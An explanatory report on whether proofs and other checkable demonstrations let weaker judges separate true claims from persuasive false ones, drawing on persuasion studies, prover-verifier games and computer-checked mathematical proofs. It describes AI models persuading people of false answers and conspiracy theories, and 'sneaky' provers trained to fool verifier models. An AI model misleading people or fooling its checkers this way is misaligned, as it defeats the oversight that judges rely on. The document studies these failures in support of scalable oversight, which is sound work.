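# Checkable demonstrations: whether proofs, simulations and predictions can separate true claims from merely persuasive ones

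## Why a judge can find false claims as convincing as true ones

People often have to decide whether to believe someone who knows more than they do, as when a juror listens to an expert witness or a manager reads an AI system's report of a flaw in the company's software. The *claimant*, a person or an AI system, makes a claim and wants others to believe it. The *judge*, a person or a weaker AI system, knows less and must accept or reject the claim. The judge can err by accepting a false claim (*wrongful acceptance*) or rejecting a true one (*wrongful rejection*). When the claimant is much better informed, argument alone may fail to separate true claims from false ones. One proposed safeguard is to ask for a checkable demonstration, such as a proof or a program, that the judge can test without trusting the claimant.

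A judge can be convinced by the case for a surprising claim and then equally convinced by the case against it. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and essayist, describes this happening to him in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (first posted in 2013), on his blog Slate Star Codex. As a young man he read *Ages in Chaos*, a work of pseudohistory by Immanuel Velikovsky, and it seemed obviously correct. Then he read the rebuttals, which seemed obviously correct too, and so did the replies to the rebuttals, for several more rounds. He escaped this cycle by reading other crackpots. One traced Noah's Flood to the fall of Atlantis, another to a change in the Earth's orbit, and another to a meteor strike, and each theory seemed practically proven. Since they could not all be right, he realized that false arguments about ancient history regularly convinced him.

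### Prior odds and the likelihood ratio

Probability theory gives this experience an exact form. Before hearing any argument, the judge gives the claim some probability, called the prior. A prior of 1% corresponds to odds of 1 to 99. Evidence changes the odds by multiplication:

odds after the evidence = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. When a judge has nothing to go on except the claimant's case, the evidence is simply that the case was convincing, so the ratio is

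P(judge is convinced, if the claim is true) ÷ P(judge is convinced, if the claim is false)

Argument is symmetric, for a given judge, claimant and subject, when the claimant is about as likely to convince the judge of a false claim as of a true one. This can happen even when the claimant is very persuasive. If he convinces 95% of judges when he is right and 95% when he is wrong, a judge's agreement is no evidence that his claim is true.

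If a claim has a 1% prior probability, a convincing argument with a likelihood ratio of 1.1 raises its odds from 1:99 to 1.1:99, a probability of about 1.1%. Reaching even odds would take one argument with a ratio of 99, or 49 independent arguments with a ratio of 1.1 each. Arguments from one claimant with one motive are hardly independent.

The chance that a true case convinces the judge cannot exceed 1, so the ratio cannot exceed 1 divided by the chance that a false case does. If half of all false cases would convince the judge, being convinced can at most double the odds that a claim is true, even if every true case would convince too. For conviction to raise a claim from a 1% probability to even odds, no more than about one false case in 99 can convince the judge.

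Alexander concludes that if false arguments in a field sound as good to him as true ones, he should ignore how good they sound and keep his prior. He therefore sides with archaeology professors and declines to hear more arguments about the Bronze Age. He applies this policy only to notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about, and trusts his own reasoning elsewhere. But he thinks most people are right to apply it widely, because otherwise a politician or a swindler could talk them into anything.

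The policy of ignoring arguments does the most harm with counterintuitive claims, which a judge thinks improbable before hearing any case for them. If 10,000 such claims each have a 1% prior probability of being true, about 100 are true. Suppose claimants convince the judge 80% of the time when they are right and 70% of the time when they are wrong. A judge who accepts every convincing claim will then accept about 80 true claims and 6,930 false ones. A judge who ignores arguments will reject all 10,000, including the 100 that are true. The policy does little harm when a claim starts at 90%, because the judge accepts it anyway and is right nine times in ten. Alexander acknowledges the drawback. In some circles "astrology doesn't work" is the belief that sounds weird, and he grants that only people who can still be persuaded by arguments can discover that something everyone takes for granted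 is wrong.

### Symmetric and asymmetric weapons

Alexander later introduced terms for this problem in *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons* (2017), also on Slate Star Codex. He calls a means of winning a dispute a *symmetric weapon* if it works as well for the side that is wrong as for the side that is right. His examples include violence, rhetoric and documentaries. A health agency can film a smoker with lung cancer, and a tobacco company can film a man who got his cancer from asbestos. He writes that a side relying on such weapons can at best hope "to win by coincidence". An *asymmetric weapon* works better for the side that is right. His example is logical debate, because logic done properly can prove only true things.

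He says this advantage appears only when everyone involved is charitable, intelligent and wise, which he admits may never happen. Logic "done properly" also requires a judge who can tell a valid derivation from an invalid one. To a judge who can't, both look like a series of plausible steps, and logic favors true claims little more than a documentary does. This makes the 2017 essay consistent with the 2013 one, in which the arguments about Velikovsky had the form of reasoning but settled nothing.

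LessWrong's reference entry *Asymmetric Weapons* records a warning by the writer Davis Kingsley that some strategies work better for the wrong side. Such a strategy is more likely to convince a judge of a false claim than a true one (a likelihood ratio below 1), so a judge who feels convinced by it should become slightly less confident in the claim.

### What selection does to the ratio

Judges usually hear arguments from people who made a career of convincing others and from AI systems whose developers trained them partly on human approval, so the arguments are seldom a random sample. Suppose a single draft of an argument has a 30% chance of convincing the judge if the claim is true and a 10% chance if it is false. The judge's being convinced is then useful evidence, because it is three times as likely when the claim is true. Now suppose the claimant writes 20 independent drafts, can predict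 which will convince this judge, and presents one of those. The chance that at least one of the 20 works is 99.9% for the true claim and 88% for the false one, so the ratio drops to about 1.14. Because the success rate for true claims is then close to 100%, nearly all further improvement in persuasion raises the success rate for false ones.

The effect is not inevitable. If claimants lose their standing whenever a claim turns out false, selection favours those who make true claims. This requires somebody to discover false claims soon enough for the loss of standing to affect selection.

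It is well established that selecting for persuasiveness produces better persuaders. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran a four-round elimination tournament among 1,154 British crowd workers and kept roughly the top tenth. In a later study, these winners shifted people's agreement with a policy stance by 7.2 percentage points, compared with 4.7 for randomly chosen crowd workers. Elite competitive debaters managed 8.3, and AI systems beat the debaters by another 4.6. Much of the AI advantage came from volume, since the AI's replies averaged 294 words and the debaters' 54. When the researchers held the AI to human length and typing speed, it only tied with debaters who had trained against it. Policy stances are not true or false in the way a physics answer is, so the experiment cannot show that selection lowers the ratio of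 true to false claims. It does show that the tournament selected for the ability to change people's views, and that a good part of the AI's ability came from giving more information than anyone could verify in a chat of about 14 minutes.

### Persuasion experiments without a check

The most direct way to test whether false claims can be as convincing as true ones is to have the same persuader argue both sides. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, did this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rated their belief in it from 0 to 100, and discussed it with a language model. The researchers told the model either to promote the theory or to debunk it, and allowed it to lie. A fact-checking system rated 91% of the theories false and 2% true, so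 a model told to promote a theory was nearly always arguing for a false claim.

In the first experiment, 1,092 participants talked to a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o whose safeguards the researchers had removed. Promoting a theory raised belief in it by 13.6 points, and debunking lowered belief by 12.1. The difference in size was not statistically significant. The ordinary GPT-4o had similar effects, raising belief by 11.9 points and lowering it by 12.9. Participants also rated the promoter's arguments as stronger than the debunker's and said the promoter told them more that was new to them. Three of four newer models raised belief by 16 to 23 points when promoting theories. The fourth, GPT-5.2, mostly ignored the instruction and argued against the theory, which lowered belief by 14 points. Belief fell because of how the model behaved, not because participants were better at spotting falsehoods.

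*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports how often an advisor changed people's answers, which translates directly into a likelihood ratio, unlike belief ratings on a sliding scale. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, then discussed five of them with an advisor for up to five minutes each and answered again. On the last of the five, the advisor always argued against the participant's first answer, so it argued for the right answer about half the time. In the first experiment, the advisor was GPT-4.5 and the last question was one the participant felt unsure about. GPT-4.5 persuaded participants in 76% of cases when it argued for the right answer and 82% when it argued for the wrong one. This implies a likelihood ratio of 0.93, though the difference could be due to chance.

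Experience with an advisor did not help by itself either. In a second experiment, nobody told the participants whether their revised answers were correct. An advisor that had argued for the wrong answer four times in a row then persuaded 89% of them, compared with 90% for an advisor that had argued for the right answer four times in a row.

AI judges can fail in the same way. In *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, Agarwal and Khanna (2025) gave five small open models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, questions from TruthfulQA, a test set whose wrong answers often mimic popular misconceptions. One copy of a model explained the correct answer neutrally, another defended a wrong answer with confidence and emotion, and a third chose between them and rated its certainty. They scored the judge by the share of its total confidence that went to wrong choices, and found that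 it often chose the false answer with high confidence. Most models made the fewest confident mistakes when the answers were 90 to 120 words long. Because only the false side was allowed to be persuasive, the experiment shows that rhetoric can mislead a weak judge, but not how much the same rhetoric would have helped the correct answer.

### How much advantage truth keeps

A reasonable opposing view is that the ratio stays well above 1 even when the judge checks nothing. True claims have more and better evidence behind them, liars have to keep their stories consistent, and people are less gullible than commonly thought.

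The best support comes from Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*. They paid quiz takers for correct answers and paid human persuaders for steering quiz takers to an assigned answer, which could be right or wrong. Quiz takers gave the persuader's answer 85% of the time when it was right and 35% when it was wrong. With Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet as persuader, the figures were 89% and 46%. The ratios of right to wrong are about 2.4 for humans and 1.9 for Claude, well above the 1 we would expect if right and wrong answers were equally persuasive. However, these ratios overstate what the arguments contributed, because they count everyone who would have picked the assigned answer anyway. Quiz takers who already know the answer will choose it whatever the persuader says.

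Jones and colleagues also found an advantage for true answers when they chose questions on which people were confident. Human advisors succeeded 65% of the time for true answers and 33% for false ones. GPT-5 succeeded 78% and 63% of the time, a gap that fell just short of statistical significance. The table converts both sets of results into likelihood ratios. Its last column applies each ratio to a claim with a 1% prior. This is an extrapolation, because neither team tested claims that improbable.

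| Study | Persuader | Success when right | Success when wrong | Ratio | A 1% claim becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues, unsure judges | GPT-4.5 | 76% | 82% | 0.93 | 0.9% |
| Jones and colleagues, confident judges | GPT-5 | 78% | 63% | 1.24 | 1.2% |
| Jones and colleagues, confident judges | Humans | 65% | 33% | 1.97 | 2.0% |
| Liu and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89% | 46% | 1.94 | 1.9% |
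| Liu and colleagues | Paid humans | 85% | 35% | 2.41 | 2.4% |

In both studies, the AI persuaded more people than the humans did, but its success was weaker evidence of truth than theirs. The selection argument predicts this, although Jones and colleagues could not rule out chance as the source of the difference in their data. Their transcripts show one mechanism. The models conceded in 8% of the conversations where they had to defend a false answer, but in only one of the 1,467 where they defended a true one. Such concessions help the judge, but GPT-5, the newer of the two models, did not concede in any of its 702 conversations.

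A debater may be less persuasive when it argues for something it doesn't believe. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) recorded four models' positions on 145 moral and other contested questions, then had the models argue before an AI judge. The models won more often when defending their own position. But when a different AI compared the arguments in pairs, it rated those that went against the model's position as better. Because the questions have no agreed answers, the result at most links persuasiveness to belief, and a claimant can sincerely believe something false.

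Costello and colleagues also report signs that true claims have an advantage. Debunking conspiracy theories moved 16% of participants by 40 points or more, compared with 7% for promoting them. Changes that large were therefore about 2.3 times as common with debunking, but this may partly reflect that participants began at 55 on average and had less room to move up than down. When the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, debunking worked about as well as before, while the effect of promotion fell by roughly two thirds, to 4.6 points. That is encouraging for a developer who controls the claimant, but a judge facing a claimant of unknown honesty cannot impose the instruction. Even with it, the model raised belief in conspiracy theories by choosing true but misleading facts.

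In the pooled data of Jones and colleagues, the remaining advantage of true cases over false ones depended almost entirely on what the judge already knew. Judges who were right and 50% confident gave in to a false case 82% of the time, while those who were right and 90% confident gave in 60% of the time. Confidence made much less difference among judges who started out wrong, as a true case persuaded 83% of the half-confident and 77% of the very confident. True cases were therefore about 1.01 times as persuasive as false ones for unsure judges and 1.28 times as persuasive for confident ones. Knowledge protects judges against false claims, but when the truth is counterintuitive, what they think they know is wrong. Most judges who started out wrong in this experiment still came round to the right answer. But judges who were just as confident, and right, abandoned the truth three times out of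 five, so judges who feel a firm belief give way can't tell from that feeling whether they are correcting a mistake or making one.

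## What a checkable demonstration is and why it might separate true from false

A judge who can't rely on feeling convinced can ask the claimant for something to test. Suppose a claimant says that 8051 is not a prime number, meaning that two smaller whole numbers multiply to give it. Few people can tell by looking, but if the claimant writes down 83 × 97, the judge can multiply the numbers, get 8051, and accept the claim without having to trust the claimant's honesty or skill.

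The pair of numbers is the *demonstration*. Multiplying them is the *check*, the procedure the judge runs on a demonstration to get a pass or a fail.

A good check is complete, sound and relevant. *Completeness* means that a true claim can pass. If a claimant correctly says that a number above 1 isn't prime, there is always a pair of smaller whole numbers that multiply to it, so he has a pair to look for. *Soundness* means that no claimant, however skilled, can get a false claim past the check. The number 8053 is prime, so a claimant who denies it can't find two smaller whole numbers that multiply to it. *Relevance* means that the check establishes the claim as the judge understands it. A judge who thinks "prime" means "odd" can multiply correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion.

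The last property is that the judge has the time, money and skill to do the check. Here the check takes a minute with a pencil, while a judge working alone would have to divide 8051 by one prime after another and would succeed on the 23rd. The gap between checking an answer and finding one widens quickly as the numbers grow. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024), a post on John D. Cook's website, gives the example of two 1,000-digit primes multiplied together. Recovering the primes from the product is practically impossible, but checking a proposed answer takes a split second.

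Completeness and soundness come from the theory of interactive proofs, which dates from the 1980s. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) describes a setting in which a trustworthy verifier with limited computing power (the judge) questions a powerful but untrustworthy prover (the claimant). Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, define soundness to mean that a cheating prover can succeed only with small probability. In their protocol that probability is at most 1/3. Since an honest prover always passes, the judge can repeat the check, and a cheating prover's chance of passing seven independent runs is at most 1 in 2,187.

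The theory does not cover relevance because its claims are mathematical statements from the start. Claims about software or refrigerators don't start out that way, so somebody has to connect them to whatever the check tests.

### Arguments, explanations, citations and expert opinion

The claimant could instead have pointed out that only about one number in nine of that size is prime. This is a reasonable argument that 8051 is not prime, but it works equally well for 8053, which is prime. When a judge weighs an argument, the verdict depends on how strong the reasons seem.

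He could also have explained that he found the factors by writing 8051 as 8100 − 49, or 90² − 7², which equals (90 − 7) × (90 + 7). An explanation describes how someone reached an answer, and it can be clear and sincere even when the answer is wrong. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, point out that a language model's account of its reasoning can omit what actually influenced the answer, so they look for evidence about the claim itself that a user can check. A reader can confirm that 83 × 97 is 8051 even if the claimant guessed the factors and made up the algebra afterwards.

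A judge given a citation to a printed table of primes can check that the table leaves out 8051, but has to trust whoever compiled it to conclude that 8051 isn't prime. An expert's word depends entirely on trust. Evidence that depends on trust isn't necessarily weak, and a mathematician who gets one such question in 1,000 wrong provides a higher likelihood ratio than many checks do. But his reliability could change if somebody paid him to mislead the judge, and the payment wouldn't affect the fact that 83 × 97 = 8051.

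### The argument in four premises

The case for asking for demonstrations runs as follows:

1. There is a check that the judge can afford to run.
2. If the claim is true, the claimant can pass the check.
3. If the claim is false, no claimant can pass it.
4. The judge can tell that the check bears on the claim.

Therefore the judge can separate true claims from false ones by seeing which of them pass.

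The argument applies to counterintuitive claims as well as ordinary ones, because none of its premises depends on how plausible the claim sounds. It also requires less of the people involved than Alexander's logical debate does. The claimant can be dishonest, and the judge needs only enough competence to run the check and understand what it tests.

The judge relies on soundness and relevance to accept a claim that passes, and also needs completeness to reject one that fails. Without completeness, the failure may only mean that true claims of this kind are hard to demonstrate. Later sections test all four premises, including in cases where a faulty checker or a badly worded statement lets a false claim through.

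An imperfect check can still be useful. Suppose a claim has a 1% prior probability of being true, and the check passes 90% of true claims and 0.1% of false ones. A pass has a likelihood ratio of 900, which raises the odds from 1:99 to 900:99, a probability of about 90%. Out of 10,000 claims, of which 100 are true, about 90 true ones and 10 false ones would pass. The judge who accepted every convincing claim let in 6,930 false ones.

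Most of this benefit comes from the low pass rate for false claims. If every true claim passed, the probability that a passing claim is true would rise only slightly, to 91%. If 1% of false claims passed instead of 0.1%, it would drop to 48%. If completeness is poor and only 5% of true claims can pass, a pass still raises a claim's probability from 1% to about a third, but 95 of the 100 true claims fail, so failing is hardly evidence against a claim.

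The judge also has to count attempts. If a false claim passes 0.1% of the time by luck, a claimant who can try 20 times gets it through about 2% of the time. Even if true claims always pass, the ratio falls from 900 to about 50. Selecting the best of many attempts weakens checks as well as arguments, but 50 is still far better than the 1.14 for the best of 20 drafts. If a check leaves no room for luck, as with 8053, extra attempts don't help the claimant.

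### Spot checks and the judge's own mistakes

Many claims are too large to check in full, so the judge may have to sample. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an organizer checking a language model's claim that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The organizer picks one requirement at random, such as a speaker's availability, and compares it with fixed records. If the schedule has *J* requirements and at least one conflict, this check finds a conflict with probability at least 1/*J*, regardless of the model's arguments.

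Checking requirements at random is a weak test when only one of 200 is in conflict. Bringing the chance of missing the conflict below 0.1% would take nearly 1,400 random draws, far more work than going through all 200 requirements once. Spot checks work when a false claim has to be wrong in many places. If one requirement in 20 is in conflict, 135 draws are enough to reach the same 0.1% threshold, even for a schedule with a million requirements.

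Guan and colleagues build on this fact by considering computations that consult a black box, such as a database or a person's judgment. They call a computation robust if changing a small fraction of the black box's answers would not change the result. To defend a wrong result, a prover must then misreport more than that fraction of the answers, so checking a small sample will probably reveal a misreported one. In a test with an image classifier as the black box, the verifier typically consulted it about 76 times, while running the largest computation directly would have required consulting it 67 million times. No efficient check exists for arbitrary black-box computations, because the result may depend on a single answer.

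People also make mistakes when they carry out checks, though classical theory assumes they don't. Extra checks make a judge less likely to accept a false claim, but Zhang and colleagues show that, once mistakes are allowed for, they also make the judge more likely to reject a true one. Suppose a judge performs each check correctly 99% of the time and a single slip leads to rejection. A true claim then survives ten checks about 90% of the time, but 135 checks only 26% of the time.

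Smaller checks can help if they are easier to do well. One of their examples is checking the product of two matrices (grids of numbers). Instead of multiplying the matrices again, the judge can multiply both sides of the equation by a random column of zeros and ones and compare the results, which catches a wrong product at least half the time. After five such rounds, a wrong product has at most about a 3% chance of passing. By their calculation, this method meets error targets that direct multiplication misses for the same effort, though they assumed rather than measured how taxing each task is for a person.

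### Prover-verifier games

Anyone can check a factorization by multiplying the factors, but a page of reasoning in ordinary English has no ready-made check. In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) proposed creating one by training two AI models, a prover and a verifier, against each other. The prover earned reward whenever the verifier answered "yes", whether or not that was correct, while the verifier earned reward for correct answers. Their interests therefore conflicted only when the correct answer was "no".

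In one experiment, a verifier had to decide whether a small grid of red and blue squares contained a blue plus sign. It could look at only part of the image, so it relied on a prover to tell it where to look. Training produced a simple demonstration in which the prover sent the location of the plus and the verifier inspected it. When there was no blue plus, the prover sent the location of the most similar-looking patch, and the verifier rejected it. The prover was then trained further to fool the verifier, which was kept fixed, and had almost no success. A verifier that had trained only with cooperative provers accepted every false case.

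The theory depends on who commits to a strategy first. If the prover does, and its messages distinguish true cases from false ones, the verifier will learn to read them and the prover will lose every false case outright. Under the scoring rule, that is worse for the prover than leaving the verifier at 50% on every case, so its best strategy is to send messages that carry no information. Anil and colleagues call this failure "flood-the-zone", after the disinformation tactic.

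Now suppose the verifier commits first to a rule such as "answer yes only if the prover points to a patch that contains a blue plus". The prover can do no better than to find the plus when there is one. Anil and colleagues proved that when the verifier commits first, the game is at equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by changing strategy, exactly when the check is complete and sound. The verifier must also commit before it sees the problem, because otherwise it can settle on the right answer to that problem without developing a check. If both players choose at the same time, good checks are still equilibria, but so is a useless outcome in which the verifier ignores the prover. A human judge has a similar reason to say in advance what would count as a demonstration.

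Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, applied the idea at OpenAI to written solutions of grade-school math problems with known answers. The prover was a large language model and the verifier a much smaller one, often with a thousandth of the prover's training compute. Training went in rounds:

1. The researchers trained the verifier to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using an even mix of both from earlier provers.
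2. They trained the prover against that verifier with reinforcement learning, assigning it one of two roles at random. In the "helpful" role it earned reward for solutions that were correct and convincing. In the "sneaky" role it earned reward for solutions that were incorrect and convincing.
3. They added the new solutions, including those that had fooled the verifier, to the verifier's training data, and started both models afresh for the next round.

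Their theorem also has the verifier commit first, and it covers every possible prover. Under these conditions, a verifier and its provers are at equilibrium exactly when the check is complete and sound. To prove one direction, suppose the check is complete and sound. The helpful prover then already gets the highest possible score, every wrong solution scores zero, and the verifier makes no errors, so no player can do better. For the other direction, suppose the verifier would give some wrong solution a score above zero. The sneaky prover could gain by submitting it, so the players were not at equilibrium. A similar argument rules out an equilibrium in which the helpful prover's solutions are wrong or unconvincing.

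The proof assumes that an error-free verifier is possible. That is close to the first premise of the argument for demonstrations, so the theorem can't show that a weak judge has a check it is able to carry out. It also doesn't guarantee that training will reach the equilibrium. In practice, Kirchner and colleagues looked for approximate soundness against a few kinds of attack. Sneaky provers needed more training to fool the verifier in successive rounds, and after the first round no attack beat verifiers a hundredth of the prover's size within the 8,000 steps allowed. With verifiers a ten-thousandth of the prover's size, training became unstable and produced rambling nonsense. The researchers suspected that such verifiers may be too weak to check the solutions, though poor training settings could also explain it. They also tested the solutions on people, which this report covers with the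 other experiments on human judges.

### The accuracy cost and the 2026 version

Kirchner and colleagues found that a prover trained to be checkable was less accurate than one trained only to be correct. The checkable prover reached about 60% accuracy, compared with about 80% for the other, whose solutions became largely unintelligible. They called the difference a "legibility tax" and suggested avoiding it by having one model solve the problem and another turn the solution into a form that people can follow.

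Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, built such a system. They trained a solver only for accuracy and then froze it. A "faithful" translator then learned to rewrite the solver's work in checkable form while keeping its answer, and a "sneaky" translator learned to write convincing cases for wrong answers. They gave the sneaky translator the correct answer so that it could avoid that answer without having to solve the problem. They proved that the game is in equilibrium exactly when the faithful translator is in fact faithful and the check is complete and sound.

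This version also requires less for completeness. The 2024 definition requires the helpful prover to get every problem right, while Kim and Lee require only that the verifier accept the translation when the solver's answer is correct. When the solver is wrong, a faithful translation should fail the check, and their training penalized the translator for making a wrong answer more convincing than average. A solver that is right 57% of the time can therefore be useful to a judge, provided the check rejects the other 43% of its answers.

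On 1,024 test problems, the solver scored 57.0% and the decoupled system 56.9%, compared with 22.3% for Kim and Lee's version of the ordinary game. The decoupled system was almost certain to match the solver's accuracy, because its translator gave the solver's answer 99.8% of the time. It is less clear how much easier the translations are to check. Sneaky translators needed more training to fool the verifier in the second round than in the first, which suggests some progress, but Kim and Lee did not test the translations on people. They acknowledge that the ordinary game may have done badly partly because its prover could not reason before writing its proof. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for separating solving from demonstrating than for this particular way of producing demonstrations.

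### Is checking easier than producing?

Much of the optimism about demonstrations comes from the belief that checking work is generally easier than doing it. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, defended this belief in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), responding to Eliezer Yudkowsky's doubt that people could verify an AI system's contributions to safety research. Christiano wrote that in research and development, verification is much easier than generation "in virtually every domain".

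John Wentworth, also an alignment researcher, argued against the general rule in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* (2022). He thinks the intuition comes from a class of problems called NP, whose solutions are by definition easy to check. His counterexample is a program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops running. Such a program is easy to write, but no procedure can decide for every possible program whether it halts.

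A commenter objected that Wentworth had left out the demonstration. A claimant who says that a program halts can supply a proof, and if he supplies none, or one too hard to follow, the judge can send the claim back. The same reply works for another example from that discussion. The product of two large primes is easy to make and hard to recognize, but whoever made it still has the primes and can hand them over, as the claimant did with 83 and 97. These examples show that a bare claim can be harder to check than to produce, which is a reason to ask for a demonstration as well.

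Christiano's best example, from the same discussion, is software security. It is extremely hard to tell whether a piece of code has a security hole, but someone who has found one can prove it by breaking in, even if the judge can't follow her reasoning. Wentworth answers that verifying that software is secure is harder than writing secure software, especially when its author wants to hide a flaw. Christiano grants this for arbitrary software, but thinks a meaningful chance of catching flaws is enough to make delegating work to AI useful. The two are partly talking about different claims. One successful attack proves that a hole exists, but proving that there is none requires ruling out every possible attack.

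The same disagreement arises over everyday products. Jason Wei, an AI researcher, says in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025) that a website like Instagram takes engineers years to build, yet anyone can quickly see whether it works. Wentworth would ask what flaws the visitor had missed. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), he says that if he researched a random object in his house, such as his chair or refrigerator, he would usually find it worse than it should be in ways he had never thought to check. Since buyers don't notice such flaws, manufacturers have little reason to fix them. A commenter replied that buyers still get far better goods than they could make themselves. That is true and supports Christiano's comparison, but the goods still have flaws that buyers miss.

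Wentworth gives his strongest example in the comments on that post. He imagines an AI system giving him a mathematical proof that a certain refrigerator is the best one for him, judged by his own long-term values. He says he couldn't verify it, because he doesn't understand his values well enough to tell whether the proof makes correct assumptions about them. Even if a program confirmed every step of the derivation, he still couldn't tell whether those assumptions were correct.

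The four-premise argument requires a check that the judge can carry out and can tell is relevant, and with the refrigerator Wentworth has no way to tell. The argument does not depend on Christiano's general rule, because a check's difficulty relative to the original work does not determine whether the judge can do it. Adding up a column of figures a second time takes as long as the first, but a judge with a free hour can do it. A check that takes a millionth of the effort of the original work may still be too much for the judge.

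## Certificates and computer-checked proofs

The factors 83 and 97 are a *certificate*, a demonstration that a fixed mechanical procedure can check. In 2026, mathematicians accepted far harder claims on the same basis. They accepted a proof of the most famous open problem in mathematics even though nobody, including the man who announced it, fully understood the proof at the time.

### A counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture

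The Jacobian conjecture is about polynomial maps, which are rules that turn one list of numbers into another using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. Every such map has a *Jacobian determinant*, which gives the factor by which the map stretches or shrinks a tiny region around each point. A negative determinant means the map also produces a mirror image. If the determinant isn't zero at a point, the map is locally reversible there, so no two inputs close to that point give the same output. The conjecture was that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map reverses the whole map.

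The problem had been open since 1939. On July 19, 2026, as Gao (2026) recounts in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, the mathematician Levent Alpöge refuted the conjecture for maps with three inputs and three outputs. Alpöge works at Anthropic, and his announcement credited the company's AI model Claude Fable with work leading to the map. It turns (x, y, z) into these three numbers:

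- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

If two different inputs give the same output, no rule can reverse the map, because the output doesn't determine which input it came from. The first input to check is (0, 0, −1/4). Since xy is 0, the first output number is 1 × (−1/4) + 0, or −1/4. Every term in the other two contains x or y as a factor, so both are 0, and the output is (−1/4, 0, 0).

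Now take (1, −3/2, 13/2). This time xy is −3/2, so 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy are both −1/2, and y² is 9/4. The three numbers are:

- (−1/8)(13/2) + (9/4)(−1/2)(−1/2) = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4
- −3/2 + 3(1/4)(13/2) + 3(9/4)(−1/2) = −12/8 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0
- 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0

The output is again (−1/4, 0, 0). A third input, (−1, 3/2, 13/2), gives the same result.

The judge must also confirm that the determinant is constant. It comes from nine slopes, which measure how quickly each output changes with each input. When x = 0, the slopes are:

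| | As x changes | As y changes | As z changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First output | 3yz + 7y³ | 8y | 1 |
| Second output | 3z + 12y² | 1 | 0 |
| Third output | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The determinant adds and subtracts six products, each with one entry from every row and every column. Here five of the products contain a zero, and the formula subtracts the sixth, 1 × 1 × 2, so the determinant is −2 for all y and z. For other values of x, the expressions for the slopes are longer, but the method is the same, and every term containing x, y or z cancels to leave −2.

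A computer algebra program can expand the determinant in full almost instantly. A judge who wants to avoid the algebra can instead calculate the determinant at random points, because a polynomial that isn't always −2 differs from −2 almost everywhere. This one has degree at most 18, so if the claim were false and the judge drew each of x, y and z at random from a million possible values, the 
determinant would equal −2 with a probability of at most 18 in a million.

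Finding the map was much harder than checking it. Terence Tao explains why in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on his blog What's new. The map has degree seven, so its determinant could have terms up to degree 18, and all of them except the constant have to vanish. His formula gives 1,329 conditions (he wrote 1,299), but the map's three polynomials have only 360 coefficients to adjust, 120 each. Some simple maps satisfy the conditions easily, such as the one that adds x² to y and changes nothing else, but they are reversible, so they aren't counterexamples. Tao concludes that a brute-force search was very unlikely to find the counterexample.

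None of this matters to a judge who runs the check. Some AI models rejected the result, though, as the section on experiments describes. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) confirmed it within a day using Isabelle, a program that checks every step of a proof. The paper also extended the counterexample to every higher dimension by adding coordinates that the map leaves unchanged. The conjecture remains open in two dimensions.

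### What a proof checker does

Checking examples can refute a claim about infinitely many cases but cannot prove it. The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, is such a claim. It concerns the zeta function, a function of complex numbers (numbers with a real and an imaginary part) that encodes how the primes are distributed. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the hypothesis is that all its other zeros have a real part of exactly 1/2. If true, it would give the best possible bound on how far the count of primes can stray from its expected value.

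On November 20, 2026, Alpöge posted a four-page note announcing that he and Claude had proved the hypothesis. He supplied about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs, instead of a conventional paper. Reading the code at one line per second without a break would take 197 days.

Most mathematicians already believed the Riemann hypothesis, so the improbable claim was that somebody had proved it. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) notes that claimed proofs appear every year and almost all are wrong. A mathematician's reputation doesn't guarantee that a proof is correct either. Michael Atiyah, who had won both of the top prizes in mathematics, announced a five-page proof in 2018 that relied on another unpublished paper. In Gizmodo's *Mathematicians Skeptical of Supposed Million-Dollar Proof*, the mathematician Daniel Litt called it incorrect,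 or at best far from complete. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* reports that a week before Alpöge's announcement, forecasters still expected a proof around 2035.

A proof in Lean is a *formal proof*, meaning one written in a language that lets a program check every step. Lean treats a statement as a type, which is a programmer's term for the kind of thing a value is, and a proof of the statement as a value of that type. A proof of "if A, then B" is a function that takes a proof of A and returns a proof of B. When an author applies this function, Lean checks that the input is a proof of A. If it isn't, Lean rejects the step, however reasonable it looks.

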